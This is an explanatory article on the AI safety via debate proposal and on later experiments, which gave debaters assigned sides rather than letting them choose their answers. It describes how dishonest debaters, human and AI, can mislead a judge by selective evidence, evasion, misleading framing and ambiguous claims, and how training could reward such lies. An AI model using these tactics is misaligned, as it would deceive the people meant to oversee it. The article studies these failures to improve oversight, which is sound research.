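# How AI debate experiments moved from debater-chosen answers to assigned sides

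## What did the 2018 debate proposal let the debaters choose?

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides which of them wins. The hope is that a system trained to win such arguments will learn to tell the truth, because an equally skilled opponent gains by exposing any lie. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, published the idea in May 2018. In their version, each debater chose the answer it would defend. In most experiments since then, the experimenter has instead told one debater to defend the correct answer and the other to defend a wrong one. How much those experiments reveal about the original idea depends on what purpose the debaters' choice served.

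### The supervision problem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) distinguish tasks a person can demonstrate from tasks a person can only judge. A system can learn the first kind, such as sorting images into classes, by imitation. It can learn the second kind from people's preferences. For example, a person can't steer a simulated robot through a backflip by hand, but can watch two attempts and pick the better one.

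The problem arises in tasks where a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. People could not have trained it by approving each move, because some of its moves looked strange or plainly wrong to expert players. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, mentions agents that work on computer security or coordinate many industrial robots.

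One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the flaw may be as hard to judge as the answer, in which case someone has to point out flaws in the alleged flaw, and so on. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving recalled that he had long thought of this as a ridiculous pile of explanation modules, each explaining the one before. AlphaGo's success changed his mind, because it showed that machine learning could be very good at two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The pile becomes such a game if each module's job is to find flaws in the previous module's output.

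### The rules

The game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question, *q*.
2. Each debater states an answer, *a*₀ and *a*₁, "which may be the same".
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, *s*₀, *s*₁ and so on, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

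The question can come with context. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether to interview a job candidate called Eve, and the context is her résumé and links to her past work. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. The five steps don't mention a correct answer, and the people who run the game don't need to know one.

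The paper's running example is a question about where to go on vacation. A person who hears only "Alaska" can't easily tell whether there is a better choice. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob, the second, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead at first. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns, no longer believing that another statement could change the judge's mind. It shouldn't stop just because the judge feels they have heard enough. After the opening answers, the judge might feel sure of Bali because they forgot about passports, and after Alice's reply, they might feel sure of Alaska because they had never heard of the expedited service.

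Even before the arguments begin, Bob's freedom to choose his own answer, in this case Bali, puts pressure on Alice to give a good one. Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. Then two moves are enough to find the best one, because if Alice names anything else, Bob can name a better place and win. Alice can win only by opening with the best destination. If an experimenter assigned Bob a bad destination, that pressure would disappear.

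Suppose Alice had responded to Bali by switching her answer to Hawaii. Hawaii is warm and, for an American, needs no passport, so it may well be the best of the three. Alice would still lose, because her original answer was Alaska and Bali was enough to beat it. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be odd for a conversation between people, who ought to learn from each other as they talk. But they are interested in where training ends up, when both debaters already use the best arguments available, and a debater that good would have said Hawaii in step 2.

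The rule that a debater must state its answer before the arguments begin and cannot change it, usually called precommitment, also keeps debates short. The considerations that bear on a vacation, such as beaches, the weather in February, and the price of flights, form an enormous branching tree, and one debate follows a single path through it. If Alice could switch to a new answer whenever the old one failed, Bob would have to refute Alaska, then Hawaii, and so on.

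### What the answer in step 2 is for

The user wants the answer, which the debaters give in step 2. The statements in step 3 are there to make training work. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, one can stop after step 2. If training has gone as they hope, a debater has learned to open with an answer that would hold up in the debate.

Irving described three options in the Future of Life Institute interview. The one that takes the least effort is to trust the system's first move, which is its answer. A more careful user could have the system play a thousand debates on the question, judged by a model trained to predict human verdicts, and see which answer holds up. Or the user could judge a few debates in person, which takes longer but shows the reasons as well as the answer.

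He also described how one debate might produce something as large as a book. Each debater writes a book on, say, metaethics, and the two then debate which is better. The judge doesn't have to read three hundred pages, because if one book contains a subtle and malicious argument, the other debater can point to that passage. Knowing this, each debater does best by opening with the best book it can write.

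All of these uses need a debater that can come up with answers. A debater trained only to defend the answers it is given has had no practice at step 2. It might still be useful, since someone could list possible answers and run debates over them, but for a book, a policy or a proof, most of the work is in producing a list that includes a good answer.

### "No one is forced to lie"

Irving and colleagues let their debaters choose what to argue for, and both may argue for the same thing, so neither debater's reward depends on fooling the judge. In a short section headed "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues contrast this with lawyers, who argue for their clients, and competitive debaters, who argue for the side the organisers assign. They give two reasons for this design.

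The first problem with rewarding one debater for deceiving the judge is that nobody knows in advance what would count as deception. The 2018 proposal covers this only briefly, but the point seems to be that the trainer must first know which answers are false. That is easy for a school exam question, but the trainer has no answer key for the questions debate is meant for.

The second reason is that the debaters get no explicit training in deception. A model that spends half its games defending answers it believes are wrong gets a lot of practice at making false claims sound true, and training reinforces whatever behavior wins.

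This second reason has its limits. Free choice means that a debate need not contain a liar, but debaters are still rewarded for convincing the judge, so if lies convince the judge, training will favour lies. Irving and colleagues concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both behave honestly, but decided that this would make matters worse. With no prior definition of honesty to check against, the two could agree on a consistent set of falsehoods and both collect the reward. They therefore proposed an adversarial game, in which a debater earns its reward by catching the other out. They also suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered.

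### The honest equilibrium

The proposal rests on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gives the example of a debater who falsely claims that quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The opponent asks for the algorithm. The liar can refuse, which looks bad, or invent one. If the liar invents one, the opponent goes through its details until the dispute comes down to simple algebra that the judge can check.

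If the claim holds, a debater that lies against a competent opponent loses more often than it would by telling the truth. Game theorists describe the resulting situation as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In the honest equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and neither could win more often by lying. Irving and colleagues hope that every equilibrium of the game is of this kind, that ordinary training methods can get close to one, and that the systems they find there will be about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures. They present these as hopes, and they treat the claim underneath as something to test in each setting. (They do offer an analogy with complexity theory, in which perfect debaters can lead a limited judge to answers far beyond the judge's own reach.)

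Kovařík and Carey turned this into a formal model, which makes the role of the chosen answer easier to see. They split the game into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. Suppose that both debaters argue as well as anyone could from any pair of answers. Each pair (*a*₁, *a*₂) then has a fixed expected payoff to the first debater, call it *v*(*a*₁, *a*₂), and picking the answers becomes a single simultaneous move in a table of known payoffs. If a coin decides who speaks first and the rules treat both sides alike, swapping the answers flips the sign:

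*v*(*a*₂, *a*₁) = −*v*(*a*₁, *a*₂).

If both debaters choose the same answer, the payoff must equal its own negative, so it is zero and each debater can expect to break even. Both choosing the true answer *a*\* is therefore an equilibrium exactly when *v*(*a*\*, *a*) ≥ 0 for every rival answer *a*. This means that a debater who argues for the true answer as well as possible never loses on average to one defending a different answer.

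Whether the truth has that property depends on the judge and the length of the debate. Kovařík and Carey study a toy version they call feature debate. The world is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the question is about some quantity computed from them. Each debater picks a number as its answer, and then the two take turns revealing entries from the list, *N* entries each. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and uses the revealed entries to form a best estimate. A debater scores well if its answer is closer to that estimate than its opponent's.

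The true answer can lose when each debater can reveal too few entries. Suppose the question is the average of the first three entries, each entry is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and all three are in fact 1, so the true answer is 1. With one revelation each, the debater who wants a high estimate reveals one of the three, which moves the judge's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3. The other debater stalls by revealing an irrelevant entry. The judge's estimate stays at 2/3, so 2/3 is the best answer to pick and beats the true answer of 1. With three revelations each, either debater can reveal all three entries alone, so the true answer wins. Kovařík and Carey prove that, in general, a feature debate with *N* revelations each favours the truth whenever the answer depends on no more than *N* entries.

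In this model, a self-chosen answer is therefore a prediction of what the judge will believe at the end of the debate. It matches the truth only if the debate can lead the judge there. Irving and colleagues raise a similar worry about people, who tend to rate arguments by whether they already like the conclusion. If the judge already believes a false opening answer, the judge might keep believing it whatever the opponent says.

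Some questions are too hard to settle in a debate of reasonable length, so debaters need a way to say so. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, "nobody can know" would be a safe answer to every question. Alice could answer the vacation question by saying that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets, including advantages that the judge finds impossible to compare. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the right balance will be difficult to strike. Experimenters would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance all the time, but might miss a case where Alice should have pleaded ignorance and Bob couldn't win by pointing that out.

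### Self-play

Irving and colleagues propose finding the equilibrium through self-play, in which a model trains against a copy of itself. Go and chess programs had reached superhuman strength this way. Self-play is especially useful for debate because the central claim assumes that the two sides are about equally strong. If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Using the same model for both is the simplest way to match them. Self-play also gives Bob a harder opponent each time Alice improves.

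None of this guarantees that the debaters will reach the honest equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest and then lose the ability to spot lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then returns to lying and wins for a while. OpenAI also said in its announcement that the success of self-play in Go gave no theoretical guarantee for debate.

The paper also gives no example of two debaters defending the same answer, although the rules permit this and the honest equilibrium makes it likely. Two copies of one model will often agree from the start, whether or not they are right. The judge can then reward the better arguer, but the trainer cannot learn from the verdict whether the shared answer was good.

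### Three decisions in one

To say that the debaters choose their answers runs together three decisions, and an experimenter can make each of them differently.

In the 2018 game, the debaters write the candidate answers that the judge decides between, which is what makes step 2 useful as an output. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the designer first sets which answers are legal for each question. If the designer allows only "yes" and "no", the debaters don't write answers, but each still picks one.

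A debater's answer is self-chosen if the debater decides which answer to defend. If the experimenter decides, the debater has an assigned side, which it must defend whether or not it believes it. Assigning sides raises both of the problems described under "No one is forced to lie". To assign one debater the truth and the other a falsehood, the experimenter has to know which is which, and the second debater then gets the practice in deception that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid.

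The remaining decision is whether both debaters may defend the same answer. When a question has only one correct answer, both debaters defend it in the honest equilibrium. Requiring them to give different answers makes this equilibrium impossible, because at least one debater must then be wrong in every game, however honest the model would otherwise have been.

The answer and the debaters' sides can be chosen separately. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later account of the research, describes training copies of an AI to argue for yes or no on a given answer. A model may well have written that answer, but the copies still have to take opposite sides. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving suggested testing debate with people by finding two experts who agree on the true answer and flipping a coin to assign them opposite sides, so that one of them can win only by lying. The image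 experiments in the 2018 paper fixed one player in advance as the liar but let that player choose the lie.

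## Did the 2018 paper's own experiments let the debaters choose?

The 2018 paper's experiments mostly did not let the debaters choose their answers. Irving and colleagues believed that the best equilibrium of debate was two honest players, but in their experiments they assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie before the game began. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the liar could pick which false answer to defend. In the game they played with people, the only possible answers were "cat" and "dog", so the liar had no choice. The paper's theoretical argument also fixes the debaters' roles.

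The justification for assigning sides is that if an honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, so a debater trained until it plays optimally would become honest without anyone telling it which answer to defend. Results from experiments with assigned sides bear on the free-choice game only if something like this inference holds.

### Fixed roles in the complexity argument

The theoretical argument uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, that takes a question *q* and returns yes or no. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

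On its own, *H* can answer only the questions it can solve. Now add Alice, who wants *H* to return yes and may give it one statement, *x*. *H* can then answer any question whose solution it can check, even if it could never have found that solution. Then add Bob, who wants *H* to return no and may reply to *x* with a statement *y*. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

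which means that there is some statement *x* that survives every possible reply *y*. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. That class includes perfect play in any game of polynomial length, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns.

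Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, whatever the truth is, so neither chooses a side and one of them always has to defend the wrong answer. This doesn't weaken the argument, which is only about who wins under perfect play, not about habits the debaters might learn in training.

The paper's best worked example is less rigid. The question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks. Twenty rounds of halving reduce a range of about a million numbers to a single number, which *H* can test. Alice can start with any total, but her best choice is the true one, because Bob then has no winning reply. So Alice chooses her own answer, but Bob's role is fixed, since he can only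 object and never offers a total of his own.

To play this game honestly, Alice must know the count, and the best known method of computing it takes exponentially long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later identified this as a limit of the 2018 framework in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, because the framework assumes that the honest strategy can simulate a computation for exponentially many steps. A real honest debater could lose because working out the truth takes too much computation.

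### The digit game

In 2018 no debaters were more capable than people, and language models were too weak to argue. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters more information than the judge instead of better reasoning. To create this information asymmetry, they showed the debaters an image and hid it from the judge. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of white handwritten digits on a black background.

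The game with six pixels runs as follows.

1. Before any debate, the experimenters train the judge, a small image classifier, to name a digit from six non-black pixels picked at random. They then freeze it.
2. Both debaters see a whole image. The judge doesn't.
3. The honest player claims the true digit. The liar claims any one of the nine others.
4. The players take turns revealing one non-black pixel each, until each has revealed three. They can pick misleading pixels, but they can't falsify a pixel.
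5. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score based on the revealed pixels. The player whose claimed digit has the higher score wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

OpenAI's post shows a game in which the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest player responds by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and the judge chooses 5.

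Nobody trained the debaters. They found their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a method in which a program tries out many possible continuations of a game, checks who wins each, and spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. Irving and colleagues ran 10,000 continuations before every move, each scored by the frozen judge. To model a liar who picks the best lie, they played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine worked. Because the search is partly random, taking the best of nine results flatters the liar, so they averaged three games for each lie. (Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate falls by a little over one percentage point.)

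| Pixels revealed | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate with precommitment | Honest win rate without precommitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The honest player wins when the judge picks the correct digit, so its win rates are also the judge's accuracy rates. The judge did far better with six pixels chosen by the players, half of them by an opponent trying to mislead it, than with six random pixels. Irving and colleagues say this is because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie.

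The liar's freedom to pick its answer mattered. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but the lies that won debates were mostly 8s and 9s. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that players may reveal only non-black pixels, because the natural way to refute an 8 is to show a black spot where an 8 would be white. If they had assigned the liar a random false digit, it would often have been stuck with a poor lie, and the honest player would probably have won more often.

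### Why precommitment made such a difference

In the version without precommitment, the liar doesn't name a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest of all ten scores, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. With four pixels, the honest debater's win rate falls from 85.2% with precommitment to 59.7% without it.

Precommitment lets the honest player choose a strategy to defeat one particular lie, whereas without it a single strategy has to defeat all nine. Suppose the image is a 4. If the liar has claimed a 9, the honest player can use every pixel to make the 4 outscore the 9. If the liar has claimed nothing, those same pixels may leave an 8 looking plausible, and the liar can switch to revealing pixels that support the 8.

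Precommitment helps because the players choose the pixels after the liar has named a digit, so the honest player can pick pixels that count against that digit and the liar can't switch to another. The gain doesn't come from giving the judge fewer digits to choose from, since for any fixed set of revealed pixels, the true digit outscores the best of the nine lies exactly when it is also the judge's top guess out of ten. Alice lost the vacation debate under the same rule when she switched from Alaska to Hawaii, and the digit game measures how much the rule helps.

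Precommitment also made the order of play matter less. In the four-pixel game without it, the honest player won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second, since the second player can respond to everything the first has done. With precommitment, the honest player won 83.8% when moving first and 86.7% when moving second. This pattern fits a rule of thumb that Kovařík and Carey derive from their model, which is that a debate is probably far from favouring the truth if swapping the order of the arguments changes the payoffs a lot.

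### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a similar game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the human judge can't see. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game.

Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice, who is honest, draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit to an eye there, so he says that the picture shows a dog playing in grass and that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals to win.

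The one-pixel limit is not very restrictive, because Alice can still claim the colour of as many pixels as she likes. If any claim is false, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so if he doesn't reveal one, he is in effect conceding that she is right.

Irving and colleagues recommend choosing sides at random "so that one agent is forced to lie" when the players are people, who may tell the truth simply because they prefer to. If both players did that, the game would end in agreement and nobody would learn whether a liar could have won. This doesn't contradict the section headed "No one is forced to lie" a page or so later, which is about something else. Neither of the worries behind free choice applies to the photograph game, because the experimenter knows what is in the photograph and nobody is training a model to deceive. They don't apply to the digit game either, because its images were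 labelled and its debaters learned nothing from one game to the next.

The evidence from the cat-or-dog game is anecdotal. Irving and colleagues played it informally at OpenAI and gave no counts. They found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew how to play, and the honest player usually won. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, who needed time to make up detailed lies. They left formal experiments for later, and acknowledged that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate works on hard moral questions.

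### From assigned wins to free choice

Does it follow that debaters left to choose would choose the truth? Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and a coin flip decides who speaks first. If both debaters give the same answer, neither has an advantage, so each wins half the time. If they differ, the debater with the true answer wins with probability *p*, which is what an experiment with assigned sides measures. Alice's chances of winning are then as follows:

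| Alice's answer | Bob's answer | In general | If *p* = 0.7 | If *p* = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | True | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True | False | *p* | 70% | 40% |
| False | True | 1 − *p* | 30% | 60% |
| False | False | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With *p* = 0.7, Alice should tell the truth whatever Bob does. If Bob is truthful, she has a 50% chance of winning with the truth and 30% with a lie. If Bob lies, her chances are 70% with the truth and 50% with a lie. Bob's position is the same, so both tell the truth. With *p* = 0.4, lying raises a debater's chance of winning by ten points in both cases, so both lie. Telling the truth instead of lying changes a debater's chance of winning by *p* − ½, whichever answer the opponent gives.

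So the inference is valid for optimal players if *p* is above one half. If there are several false answers, the true one must win more than half the time against each, which is why it mattered that the liar in the digit game could try all nine wrong digits. An honest win rate of 40% could still be much better than the judge would do alone with ten answers to choose from, but at that rate debaters free to choose their answers would lie.

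It would also be hard to detect a problem from the win rates, because two debaters who always lie each win half their games, as do two who always tell the truth. Assigning one debater to lie is useful because it produces the cases in the two middle rows of the table, which would rarely occur if well-trained debaters chose their own answers.

On some questions, *p* is low even when both sides argue perfectly. In Kovařík and Carey's toy model, the honest debater can lose when the true answer depends on more facts than a debater has turns to reveal. Misleading evidence makes this worse. When the liar reveals a fact that seems to refute the true answer, the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fact that explains it away. A liar with enough such facts can use up all of the honest debater's turns.

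The value of *p* applies to a single question, but experiments report an average over many. An average of 70% could mean that the truth has a 70% chance of winning on every question. It could also mean that the truth always wins on 70% of questions and always loses on the rest, in which case a debater that can tell the two kinds apart will lie on the second kind. In the digit game, the honest player lost 11.1% of games. A free debater that searched as thoroughly as those players did would notice many of the images on which a false 8 or 9 wins, and would have good reason to claim it. The result therefore supports the prediction that free debaters would be honest about most digits, but not the stronger claim that honesty beats any liar.

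A later rerun of the pixel experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, tested this more directly by letting the first debater choose its answer. The second debater had no answer of its own and only tried to lower the judge's score for the first debater's answer. The debaters played perfectly and revealed four of each image's 36 squares to a frozen judge. On MNIST, the first debater chose the true digit for about 95% of images. On a set of clothing images, altered so that simple cues no longer revealed the class, it chose the true class for only about 73%.

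The opponent may explain only part of that honesty. Averaging the judge's guesses over every possible set of four squares, without any debaters, gave the true digit 93.5% of the time. The opponent did make a difference compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser picks both the answer and the evidence. The adviser was right on 90.4% of the digits and about half of the altered clothing images. The opponent seems mainly to have kept the first debater away from rare sets of squares that fool the judge.

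In another version of the rerun, the second debater also chose an answer, after seeing the first one's, and could choose the same one. With judges that had trained on the debates themselves but couldn't see the debaters' claims, the first debater was still right about 89% to 94% of the time on MNIST, but the judges' accuracy was only about 58%, no better than on random squares. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* attributes this to the debaters often claiming the same digit. When they do, they are in the top row of the payoff table, where each has an even chance of winning whatever it reveals, so neither has a reason to reveal anything informative.

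### How strong was the liar?

A measured *p* applies only to the liar who took part. This is a minor worry in the digit game, because the search had full access to the judge and came close to the best possible play for both sides. But every pixel was genuine, so the liar could mislead only by choosing which pixels to show, and the honest player never had to refute an invented fact. The paper's central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, covers much more than misleading selection.

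The debaters in the cat-or-dog game could invent things, but they were people making up lies on the spot, and they needed the judge to slow down. An AI system might easily keep a detailed false story consistent. Greater ability would also help the honest debater, and we can't tell from these informal games which side would gain more.

The inference also depends on training reaching optimal play, and neither experiment trained a debater. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published six months after the debate paper, called the MNIST results promising but noted that debate produces aligned systems only if training converges to an equilibrium in which both debaters try to help the user. Irving and colleagues were unsure about play that is only close to optimal, which is all any practical system can achieve. They hoped that debaters near the equilibrium would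 sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and conceded that this was "far from a solid argument". The payoff table suggests one reason for caution, because if *p* is 0.52, honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by only two percentage points, and training on noisy human verdicts might take a very long time to pick up that advantage.

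## Who took which side in the human debate trials of 2019 and 2020?

In OpenAI's human trials, the experimenters assigned one person to defend the correct answer honestly and another to defend a wrong one. People played the debaters because language models were still too weak to argue, and because debating over pixels in the digit game couldn't test how people judge arguments about physics or law.

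Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), therefore proposed replacing both AI debaters with people and keeping the human judge. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a computer, except that here the person would not be hidden. The experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. People picked at random may be bad liars, so an experiment with them could find that honesty wins even though more practised liars would have beaten it.

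### Why the experimenters assigned the sides

Debate is meant for questions that have no answer key. Irving and Askell point out that if there were one, people could train a model on it directly. But without an answer key, experimenters can't tell whether a debate ended with the right answer, so Irving and Askell's first requirement is that the experimenters know it.

There must also be a plausible false answer, or the honest debater will win however poor the judge is. The debaters must know more than the judge, since otherwise the judge could simply be asked for the answer. The honest debater must not win through human "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact, or the extra time it takes to make up a lie, because an AI system might have none. In the cat-or-dog game, for example, a judge could expose the liar by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible.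 Judges who read a finished transcript get fewer of these clues.

The full argument for the true answer must also be too long to fit in the debate, or the debate would be trivial. The judge must be able to check at least some facts. If both debaters saw a coin land and the judge didn't, their arguments can't help the judge tell how it landed.

None of this strictly requires assigned sides, but two honest experts would agree with each other, as two honest players would in the cat-or-dog game. So Irving and Askell again proposed choosing one debater to lie. The question would be one whose answer both debaters, or their whole field, accept.

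One drawback is that experts in a subject may have no practice at building a coherent false story. Irving and Askell warn that "they may be experts only in trying to tell the truth". If only the liar argues badly, a win for the honest debater is misleading.

### The layperson who believed the liar

People at OpenAI tried a few informal expert debates on theoretical computer science. One question was whether two classes of problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. Both are defined by how often an algorithm that makes random choices must be right. BPP requires a comfortable margin, say two times out of three, while PP requires only more than half the time, however slightly. The debaters could point to a snippet of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question.

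To reduce cues about who was lying, the debaters wrote most of the transcript with little input from a layperson who was present, and then showed it to several other laypeople. Even the layperson in the room sided with the dishonest debater. That layperson had misunderstood the question, which the honest debater could easily have corrected but never found out about.

In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can decide whether any input makes a logical circuit's output true. Both debaters knew quantum computing and held the same beliefs about the answer, but one had to lie. The liar claimed that a known algorithm solves the problem in roughly *N*² steps for *N* inputs. The honest debater said the problem probably takes exponential time, and pressed for the exact rule by which the algorithm changes the computer's state.

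A quantum state assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible outcome, and the squares of the amplitudes must add up to one. The liar's rule subtracted an amount from one amplitude and added it to another. The honest debater worked out the two new amplitudes and pointed out that their squares no longer added up to one. The liar replied that a measurement after each step would fix this, and the honest debater answered that the laws of physics must also hold before the measurement. The debate then reached its limit, and all the judges, including several who saw only the transcript, picked the honest debater.

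Irving and Askell tell readers not to treat the transcript as real data. The question also has no proven answer, so which side counted as "correct" depended partly on expert opinion. Askell described the debate at the EA Global conference in London in 2018. She said that people seemed to change their views in the right direction, but that there wasn't enough data to be sure.

### The physics trials

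A team at OpenAI worked on this problem in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduce it with the example of a physicist who is paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson, and so has an incentive to give lazy and incorrect ones. If some set of rules could make human experts give helpful answers to people who can't check them, similar rules might work for training AI systems.

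The debaters argued about short, tricky problems from the book *Thinking Physics*. One problem is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that much water. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The target was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

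Even in physics, it was hard to find questions with one clearly right answer. Some looked promising until the team began to write the dishonest arguments and found a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. A question about the odd behaviour of slinkies failed because the honest side had little to argue with. Videos show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation of why.

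### Two designs that later came back

The team first planned a more conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and many workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, would judge the transcripts. The researchers would compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. In the easier one, judges would answer the question before seeing any argument. In the harder one, they would answer after reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct answer or an incorrect one. The harder baseline resembles what later researchers called consultancy.

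The team gave up this plan partly because the crowd workers rushed. But even smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the truth. Barnes and colleagues then decided that honesty should win almost every time, rather than just slightly more often than a baseline. A 90% target was also much quicker to test, because a few debates could show that a set of rules failed. From then on they mostly debated among themselves, changed the rules after each kind of failure, and described the failures instead of reporting win rates.

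Barnes and colleagues also tried debates about a text that both debaters could read in full while the judge saw only limited quotes. Reading-comprehension debates using the 2022 QuALITY dataset have much the same information asymmetry. Barnes and colleagues preferred physics because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. A judge who hasn't read a story can still understand a quote from it, but may not know what "displacement" means even after seeing the whole argument.

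Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to split up hard judgments, ran a related experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert. One expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotes. A second expert looked for quotes that undermined each step. The first expert wrote the statement in dispute, much as a debater does in the 2018 game, but the second had to attack it whether or not it was true.

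### What the dishonest debaters did

The dishonest debaters in the physics trials often won by avoiding the point. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had varying density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The debaters kept repeating the most compelling parts of their cases instead of narrowing the debate to one disagreement.

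Sometimes the dishonest debater controlled the framing of the problem. They divided it up in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framing. An honest debater who only attacked this argument did worse than one who had made their own. The new rules therefore had both debaters write an argument at the same time and then object to each other's.

To stop evasion, Barnes and colleagues made the debate recursive, which means that each round deals with one piece of the round before.

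1. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters.
2. Each may object to any part of the other's argument.
3. The debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round, and whoever wins it wins the game.

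This made ambiguity a bigger problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air bubble or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The dishonest debater meant the ice alone when the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air when the honest debater attacked the claim about spilling. A judge who sees only one of these exchanges has no reason to suspect the trick, and explaining it takes more than 250 characters.

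The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement at issue. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with the number of primes up to 20. There are eight, but the dishonest debater says nine, arguing that there are five up to 10 (there are four). To support this, the dishonest debater claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, the claim is true, because 5 and 7 are prime, but the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice. If the range excludes 5, the claim is false, because 7 is the only prime. When the honest debater asks a saved copy of the dishonest debater which range it means, either answer exposes a mistake. If different copies answer differently,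 the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

Questioning a saved copy of a debater extends precommitment from the answer to every claim made in support of it. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said she had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might use, but there were far too many. Questioning the copy gets the same commitment, but only for the claims that turn out to matter.

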